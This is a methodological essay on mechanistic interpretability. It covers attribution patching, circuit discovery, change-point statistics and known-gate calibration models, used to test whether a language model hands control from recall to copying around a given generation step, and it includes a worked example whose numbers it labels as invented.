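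The large errors on facts are a problem for the Eiffel Tower test. Completing a fact relies on recall, while the name task relies heavily on heads that copy. If the same pattern held in the Eiffel Tower test, a researcher would estimate the influence of copying fairly well and the influence of recall badly, which would distort the control share. Some of the difference in error may come from the prompts, since Zhang and Wang swapped names in the name task and inserted a random word in the fact task. But they also inserted random words in a task about completing years, and there the five-step correction reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B to 6.5%.

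The results on facts also show how two methods could agree and both be wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. The two methods may have made different errors, but even if they had agreed closely, both would have been far from the exact effects.

Averaging attribution patching scores over more sentences does not necessarily make them more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign on different prompts of one task, so averaging does not cancel it out. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

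That regularity makes the errors easier to correct. The researchers patched some components exactly on a set of calibration prompts, then added each component's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error by 75% to 79%. When they had only one prompt, they exactly patched a small sample of components whose estimates ranged from the lowest to the highest, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They used the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using every patch on the components with the largest estimates.

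However, corrections learned before step 20 may not apply after it. For the recall component, for example, the estimate was too small by 0.34 before the step and by 4.83 after it. A researcher looking for a switch should therefore calibrate separately on each side of the step.

### A model where the estimates failed

The reliability of attribution patching can also differ between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right" or removing the text, and estimated how much each layer affected the error in the predicted movement. In GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model, attribution patching and exact patching had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the other model,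 the correlation was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero.

Some of the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When the instruction gave the opposite direction, attribution patching found effects close to zero or slightly positive in four layers where exact patching found strongly negative ones. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still only 0.097 when they left these instructions out.

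The numbers may not apply to language models, which produce tokens instead of movements. But a researcher who had checked attribution patching only on GR00T N1.7 would have had no reason to expect it to fail on π0.5, so the method needs to be checked against exact patches on each model studied.

### Why a new list of components need not mean a new mechanism

Researchers often turn attribution scores into a *circuit*, a small set of components or connections that accounts for most of a behaviour. If the circuit for the steps before step 20 differs from the circuit for the steps after it, the model has not necessarily switched mechanisms.

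Changing the attribution method can change a circuit more than changing the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied integrated gradients and relevance patching to six tasks in five models. On the same example, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The paper also listed, for each method and task, the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The two methods' lists for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either), while the lists that integrated gradients produced for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

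The results also depend on the size of the units. When integrated gradients ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 89% of an example's top components were on the task's list, but removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With single neurons, only 4% of an example's top neurons were on the list, but removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's.

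Comparing lists of important heads and MLP blocks across steps could miss a switch at step 20, because the same MLP blocks are important for nearly every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared on all six tasks' lists were MLP blocks. Comparing lists of neurons could instead suggest a switch that didn't happen, because those lists might change at every step even if the mechanism stayed the same.

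*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that circuits for the same mechanism can contain very different connections. The researchers gave five Pythia models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the next word should be D, and varied how common the words were. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. In the largest model, three runs on different samples of equally common words had only 21% to 27% of their connections in common. Yet across the five models, circuits did almost exactly as well on another sample as on the one used to find them. Using integrated gradients instead gave another set of connections, whose overlap with ACDC's was 0.28 to 0.60.

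The model seems to have several routes that can perform the same task, and small differences in the input determine which ones an algorithm keeps. Tokens 16 and 24 of the Eiffel Tower sentence differ from each other far more than two samples of equally common words do. Different top components before and after step 20 therefore aren't enough to show that the model switched mechanisms.

A better test in the same study used small models trained on a task where the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. The model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads harmed copying but not memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the opposite, so the models used different components for the two rules.

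The researchers then added the connections found in only one rule's circuit to the core that the circuits shared. These connections did not help with the other rule. In the Pythia models, by contrast, connections found only with words of one frequency helped 81% to 97% as much with other words. The overlap between circuits also differed, but the failure to transfer is the stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ.

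For the Eiffel Tower sentence, the researcher could add the connections found only after step 20 to the shared core and check whether they also help before step 20. If they help equally before and after, the new list is not evidence of a new mechanism. The leaflet would again need to contain early facts that the model could copy. The researcher would also have to select connections separately for each step, because the circuits in the study apply to all token positions at once.

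### Three dates for one choice

Even methods that agree that something changed can disagree about when. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. On 30 items, they estimated the layer at which the model began to favour one document, using three readouts:

| Readout | Median onset |
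|---|---|
| Preference between the first words of the two answers, reading each layer as if it were the last | Layer 4.5 |
| Signal from MLP neurons whose activity predicts the chosen document | Layer 11 |
| Signal from attention only | Layer 15 |

Assefa and Cho conclude that the neurons reflect a later commitment rather than the first appearance of the preference. They also pushed the hidden state at layer 13 along a direction that tracks the chosen document. Pushing one way raised the share of answers taken from the second document to 74.7%, up from 51.5%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the state at layer 13 affects the choice, but it does not show that the early preference at layer 4 or 5 does.

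These onsets are layers in the network, not generation steps, so they do not show when a switch happens during generation. But methods could disagree about step 20 in the same way if one measures an early preference and another a later commitment. A researcher should say which quantity each method's estimated step refers to, and should not average the estimates.

Methods can also disagree because they use different thresholds for the onset, since an effect that rises gradually passes a low threshold several tokens before a high one. Researchers should therefore define the onset the same way for every method, for example as the step at which the effect passes half its maximum.

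### A protocol for cross-checking

Before comparing methods, the researcher should fix the suspected steps, the two sets of components, the donor runs and the score to explain. On one group of sentences, the researcher can use a probe to find the range of steps and exact patching to find the copying and recall components. The comparison should then use other sentences. If the researcher instead used each method's own top components, the methods would measure different versions of "copying" and could disagree for reasons unrelated to the switch.

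The researcher should then compare how much copying's share changes across the suspected steps. Rankings are not enough, as these invented results show:

| Method | Step 16: copying, recall | Step 24: copying, recall | Change in copying's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1, 5 | 5, 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.91 |
| Relevance patching | 2, 4 | 5, 4 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Exact patching | 1, 5 | 5, 4 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

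All three methods rank recall first at step 16 and copying first at step 24, so their rankings fully agree on a switch. Attribution patching is the only method by which copying appears to take over almost completely, because it gives recall an effect of 0.5 at step 24. Exact patching gives an effect of 4, so recall is still active there and the model is blending the two mechanisms.

Including a method that does not depend on the donor run also helps. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that uses paraphrases instead. The method computes how the model's error on a task would change with each of its weights, averages these gradients over several wordings, and finds the directions that different examples of the task share. It then ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had already identified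 every head in the method's top ten for the name task.

If this method and attribution patching rank the same components highly, a badly chosen donor is less likely to explain the result. But both methods rely on gradients, so a saturated response could distort both rankings. The paraphrase method also ranks components without showing which word they promote, so it can't be used to calculate a control share.

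Exact patches should settle the remaining disagreements. With ten copying heads and ten recall components, patching each one at ten steps takes 200 passes per sentence for each donor, so the final claim need not rest on estimates. If there are too many candidates for that, the researcher can patch the ones on which the methods disagree most, plus a random sample of the rest, in equal numbers before and after step 20. The sample should include components that every method scored near zero, since the methods may all miss the same component. The researcher should also patch each set as a whole, because the separate effects may not sum to the effect of the set. Even these exact effects include any self-repair by later components.

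## Which combination of results supports which explanation: a worked example

Each test of the suspected switch at step 20 leaves at least two explanations open, so reaching a conclusion requires several tests that fail in different ways. The table lists the result each explanation predicts. The last column describes what happens to the two mechanisms when the researcher holds the text fixed.

| Explanation | Probe trajectory in one run | Variance between runs | Patching map (diagonal) | Narrow ablation windows | Teacher forcing |
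|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt handover | Jumps within two tokens and stays | Near its maximum while some runs have switched and others have not, otherwise near 0 | Recall has the effect before step 20, copying after it | The losses swap within two tokens | The swap remains |
| Gradual handover | Climbs over many tokens | Near 0 if runs climb together, moderate if not | Both have effects around step 20, but only one at each end | The losses swap over many tokens | The swap remains |
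| Blend | Stays at or drifts through middling values | Near 0 | Both have effects at every step | Both removals matter at every step | Both effects remain |
| Between-run mixture | Level, near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others | Near its maximum throughout | One has effects in each run, both in the average | One removal matters in each run, both in the average | Remains between different leaflets only |
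| Readout or sampled text only | May jump | Any value | No change at step 20 | No change at step 20 | No change, whichever word the researcher forces |
| **Pairs the test cannot separate** | Abrupt handover and readout only | Gradual handover and blend, if runs move together; abrupt handover and mixture, at a single step | Blend and mixture, after averaging; steady blend and readout only | The same pairs as for patching | Any two of abrupt handover, gradual handover and blend |

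The between-run row describes runs that never switch mechanisms. At step 20, their variance can look the same as that of runs that switch abruptly at different steps, but it is just as high at every other step.

The last explanation overlaps with the blend because it requires only that the control share stay constant, whether at 0.5 or any other value. If both mechanisms have steady effects while the probe jumps, the model is blending them and only the readout has changed.

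The ablation column requires removing both mechanisms. *DecodeShare* reports a coarser sweep that removed only one set of directions in Llama-2-7B's hidden state, during the early, middle or late third of its worked maths solutions. All three removals did substantial damage, and the middle one did the most. The directions therefore matter throughout, but the sweep doesn't show whether a second mechanism shares control with them.

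Under teacher forcing, two runs with the same leaflet and the same text are identical, so a mixture of mechanisms can remain only across different leaflets. The forced text should also be the model's own, because forcing someone else's could change the balance of mechanisms that the researcher wants to measure. In See and colleagues' summarisation network, the average weight on copying was about 0.47 late in training, when the network was given human-written summaries, but 0.83 when it wrote its own.

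### From suspicion to verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes sentences about 200 landmarks, all on the same plan as the Eiffel Tower sentence. Each landmark has its own leaflet. The researcher prepares several versions of each leaflet, changing one detail at a time, so that the remembered word and the leaflet's word differ at each step from 14 to 26.

The researcher randomly assigns 100 sentences to a discovery half and keeps the other 100 for testing. In the discovery half, the researcher runs a change-point test on the probe's linear score for each sentence. The median change point is step 20, and 90% of the change points fall between steps 18 and 22. The researcher also uses this half to identify the copying and recall components by exact patching.

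The split matters because a search for the largest change will find something even in noise. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance*, explain that finding and testing a change on the same data can make the p-values too small. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) describes another way to split the data, using odd-numbered readings to find the change and even-numbered ones to test it. But neighbouring tokens share almost all of their text, so it is safer to split by whole sentences.

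*Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) found that splitting the data limits the ability to detect changes, since only half of the data goes into the search. It favours a method that uses all the data and corrects the p-value for the search. With a language model, generating more leaflets may be easier than making this correction.

Before looking at the test half, the researcher fixes the rules for the verdict:

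- A handover requires an average control share below 0.2 over steps 14 to 16 and above 0.8 over steps 24 to 26.
- A handover counts as abrupt if the 95% interval for its width does not extend beyond two tokens, and as gradual if the whole interval lies above two tokens.
- A blend requires an average share between 0.2 and 0.8 in both periods.
- Any other result leaves the question open.

The researcher then removes copying at one step, records how far the copied word's score falls relative to the remembered word's, and starts the next step from an intact run. Removing recall shifts the scores the other way. Testing each removal separately at 13 steps in 100 sentences takes 2,600 passes. The table gives the average shifts and the results from a simulated blend.

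| Step | Handover: copying, recall | Handover: control share | Blend: copying, recall | Blend: control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3, 5.7 | 0.05 | 2.1, 3.9 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 0.3, 5.7 | 0.05 | 2.7, 3.3 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 1.2, 4.8 | 0.20 | 2.85, 3.15 | 0.475 |
| 20 | 4.2, 1.8 | 0.70 | 3.0, 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 5.4, 0.6 | 0.90 | 3.15, 2.85 | 0.525 |
| 22 | 5.7, 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.3, 2.7 | 0.55 |
| 26 | 5.7, 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.9, 2.1 | 0.65 |

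In the handover data, the average share climbs from 0.05 to 0.95 between steps 18 and 22, which meets the first rule. The average does not give the width of the switch in a single sentence, because sentences that switch at different steps would spread the climb over more steps.

The researcher estimates the width by fitting a ramp to each sentence separately, leaving the ramp's start and width free. The fitted widths average 1.8 tokens with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the standard error is 0.2 and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 2.2. Each sentence counts as one observation because successive readings are correlated, and *Understanding thermoregulatory transitions during haemorrhage by piecewise regression* (2010) warns that ignoring such correlation makes intervals too narrow.

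These fitted widths are too long, because a ramp cannot be shorter than one token and noise can only stretch an abrupt switch. The researcher corrects for this by running the same fit on simulated handovers of known width:

| True width in tokens | Average fitted width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 |

According to the table, a measured width of 1.8 corresponds to a true width of 1.5 tokens, with an interval from 1 to 2. The handover therefore counts as abrupt on average.

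The average could still hide a few gradual handovers. If 95% of the sentences switched in one token and 5% took ten, the fitted widths would also average 1.8. Khan, Chiu and Dubin (2012), in *Therapeutic hypothermia*, had a similar problem with the body temperatures of 38 rats that had lost blood. Their curve joins two straight lines with a bend of half-width γ, and γ = 0 gives a sharp corner. Their model allowed each rat to belong to either an abrupt group or a gradual one, and they estimated that about 39% were gradual. An earlier version that assumed a gradual change in every rat gave an unreasonable estimate of how much the widths varied. The same approach would estimate the proportion of landmark sentences with a gradual switch.

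Four more checks rule out the remaining explanations:

- In 97 of the 100 sentences, the share starts below 0.2 and ends above 0.8, so this is not a mixture of runs that never switch.
- At step 20, the variance between sentences is 0.14 after subtracting noise. That is two thirds of the 0.21 possible with an average of 0.70, as expected if most sentences have either switched or not.
- The average share is already 0.70 when the model computes the scores for step 20, so the word sampled there cannot have caused most of the switches. Forcing other plausible words at steps 18 and 19 does not prevent the rise either.
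- Exact patching gives shares within 0.1 of those from ablation, as does holding later components at their original outputs during each removal, so self-repair explains little of the pattern.

The verdict is an abrupt handover near step 20 in nearly all the sentences, with a small proportion of gradual ones still possible.

### The same analysis on a blend

In the simulated blend, the share stays at 0.35 until step 14, rises linearly to 0.65 at step 26, and then stays there. The discovery half doesn't reveal that the change is gradual, because a test that allows only one change in level places it at step 20, the midpoint of the rise.

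A two-by-two table of accuracy losses also can't distinguish the blend from the handover, because only removing the stronger mechanism changes which word ranks first. In the blend, recall is stronger before step 20 and copying is stronger after it, so the losses form the same crossed pattern as in the handover.

The shares average 0.375 over steps 14 to 16 and 0.625 over steps 24 to 26, which meets the rule for a blend and changes the verdict. A rule that required only a significant rise would have classified both data sets as handovers, because 100 sentences are enough to detect a rise of 0.25.

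The other results are consistent with this. No sentence goes from below 0.2 to above 0.8, and the variance at step 20 is close to 0, out of a possible 0.25. The fitted ramps are about 12 tokens wide, which is the full length of the sweep, so the climb might extend beyond it. The researcher has to test steps outside the sweep to rule out a very slow handover. In this example, steps 8 and 29 give 0.35 and 0.65 again.

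### Testing the tests on models with a known gate

Researchers can use simulated shares to check the statistics, but to check whether ablation and patching recover the right shares from a real network, they need a network whose balance between mechanisms they can observe.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained suitable networks with up to 1.7 billion parameters and released them publicly. Each has a second output layer that copies words from the preceding text. At every token, the model computes the probability c of opening this copying route and the probability s of closing it again because nothing in the text is suitable. The weight on copying is

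λ = c · (1 − s)

and the probability of the next word is

P(word) = (1 − λ) · M(word) + λ · K(word)

where M is the prediction of the ordinary output layer and K is the prediction of the copying layer. Godey and Artzi added the copying layer to improve training and chose this kind of gate for convenience. Using the gate to calibrate tests for mechanism switches is a proposal.

The researcher would first record λ over many texts and pick stretches where it jumps, climbs slowly or stays in the middle. A colleague who has not seen λ would then run the whole analysis, and the two would compare results. Lasting jumps might be hard to find, since λ averaged only 0.091 in the 135-million-parameter model. Versions whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens use the copying layer more evenly, so they may produce more middling values.

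Researchers could also set the gate by hand. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, did this with the network of See and colleagues, whose gate g is the weight on generating a word from the vocabulary. They imposed a minimum m:

new g = m + (1 − m) · g

With a Copy-Paste model, the researcher could make the gate value λ jump within one token, ramp over ten tokens or stay at 0.5, all on the same text. This would test ablation and patching but not the probe. The gate acts after the last hidden state, so changing λ while the text is fixed doesn't change any hidden state. Testing the probe therefore requires natural changes in λ.

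The gate λ is an imperfect standard for checking the tests because it gives the overall weight on copying, not copying's share of a particular word's probability. If λ is 0.5, and the copying distribution K gives "1950" a probability of 0.9 while the other distribution M gives it 0.2, then copying supplies 0.45 of the total probability of 0.55, or 82%. The researcher has to compare each test's result with whichever of these two quantities the test measures.

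Second, the ordinary part of the network can copy too. Godey and Artzi counted four attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, compared with 13 to 15 in models without the copying layer. Wilber and colleagues found the same problem in the older network, which often produced the next word of a phrase it was already copying when g was high. They also measured an average gate value of 0.204 over all tokens but 0.915 at the ends of sentences, so the weight on copying drops sharply at a full stop. An analysis that counted these brief drops as handovers would produce false positives and fail the test.

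Other designs offer different known answers:

- **A change at a chosen token.** Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, describe a small set of extra weights that act only from a chosen token onwards. They proved that all earlier internal states are identical to those of the original model. A researcher could train such weights to copy from leaflets and switch them on at step 20. The change in weights would be abrupt, but copying might still build up over several tokens, because the keys and values stored before step 20 come from the original weights.
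- **One source per token.** In *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024), a learned variable chooses which of several models writes each token. These texts contain abrupt switches at known steps and no blends.
- **Labelled words.** *Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016) describes an older network with a switch between copying and generating. The correct setting is available for every word during training, so it could serve as a label for a probe.
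- **Known components.** Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to carry out specified algorithms with known components. These models would test whether patching and attribution find the right heads.

A method that passes on any of these models could still fail on an ordinary one. Copy-Paste models mix two finished predictions at the end, while an ordinary model adds recall and copying together throughout its layers. But if a method fails when the correct answer is known, there is little reason to trust its results when the answer is unknown.

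### False alarms and the smallest detectable transition

The false-positive rate is the proportion of data sets without a handover in which the analysis still reports one. To measure it, the researcher needs many realistic data sets for which the true result is known. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) builds such data sets by keeping the structure of real data and setting the true result in advance. Its main generator rebuilds each answer from group averages, then adds back the part the averages did not explain, with a random sign.

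For the landmark sentences, the researcher could fit a curve to each sentence's shares and keep the leftover errors. Adding these errors to a flat line or a blend gives a new data set with no handover. Any sign flip should apply to all the errors in a sentence, because flipping them separately would destroy the correlation between neighbouring tokens. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including the split and the choice of step, on perhaps 1,000 of these data sets. If the procedure finds no handover in any of them, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%.

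Checking results on a held-out half of the data reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search for patterns in language models' errors. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that any pattern was due to chance. In one configuration, the search still found a pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles, and a pattern survived the check on held-out data in 8.4%.

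Simulated shares do not test the earlier stages of the analysis, such as choosing the heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The researcher should therefore run the full analysis on an untrained copy of the model, and on sentences that the trained model entirely recalls or entirely copies.

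A verdict of "no handover" needs the opposite check, on cases where a handover certainly occurred. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) included a check of this kind when testing whether models can report changes to their own hidden states. A model trained to report such changes reported one in all 100 trials with a change and in none of 100 sham trials, so the procedure could produce a positive result. A Copy-Paste model with an imposed jump could serve as the known positive case here.

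To find the smallest detectable transition, the researcher simulates handovers of increasing width until the analysis classifies at least 80% of them as gradual. In the worked example, it does so only if the average fitted width is above about 2.6 tokens. With 100 test sentences, the smallest detectable true width would be about 2.6 tokens. With 25 sentences, the standard error doubles and the smallest detectable width rises to about 3.2 tokens.

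Experiments on real data may need far more runs than you would estimate from a clean simulation. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* tested how often a statistical comparison could distinguish simulated neurons whose activity steps from those whose activity ramps. With 40 trials, it was right 68% of the time. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials with simple noise and about 320 with realistic noise. As the ramps became more erratic, the comparison still classified steps correctly but increasingly misclassified ramps as steps.

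Researchers should therefore report separate error rates for abrupt handovers, gradual handovers and blends, and repeat the simulations with different kinds of noise. Hamilos and colleagues mention evidence that changing the distribution used to generate synthetic data can reverse the classification, even when the true answer is known.
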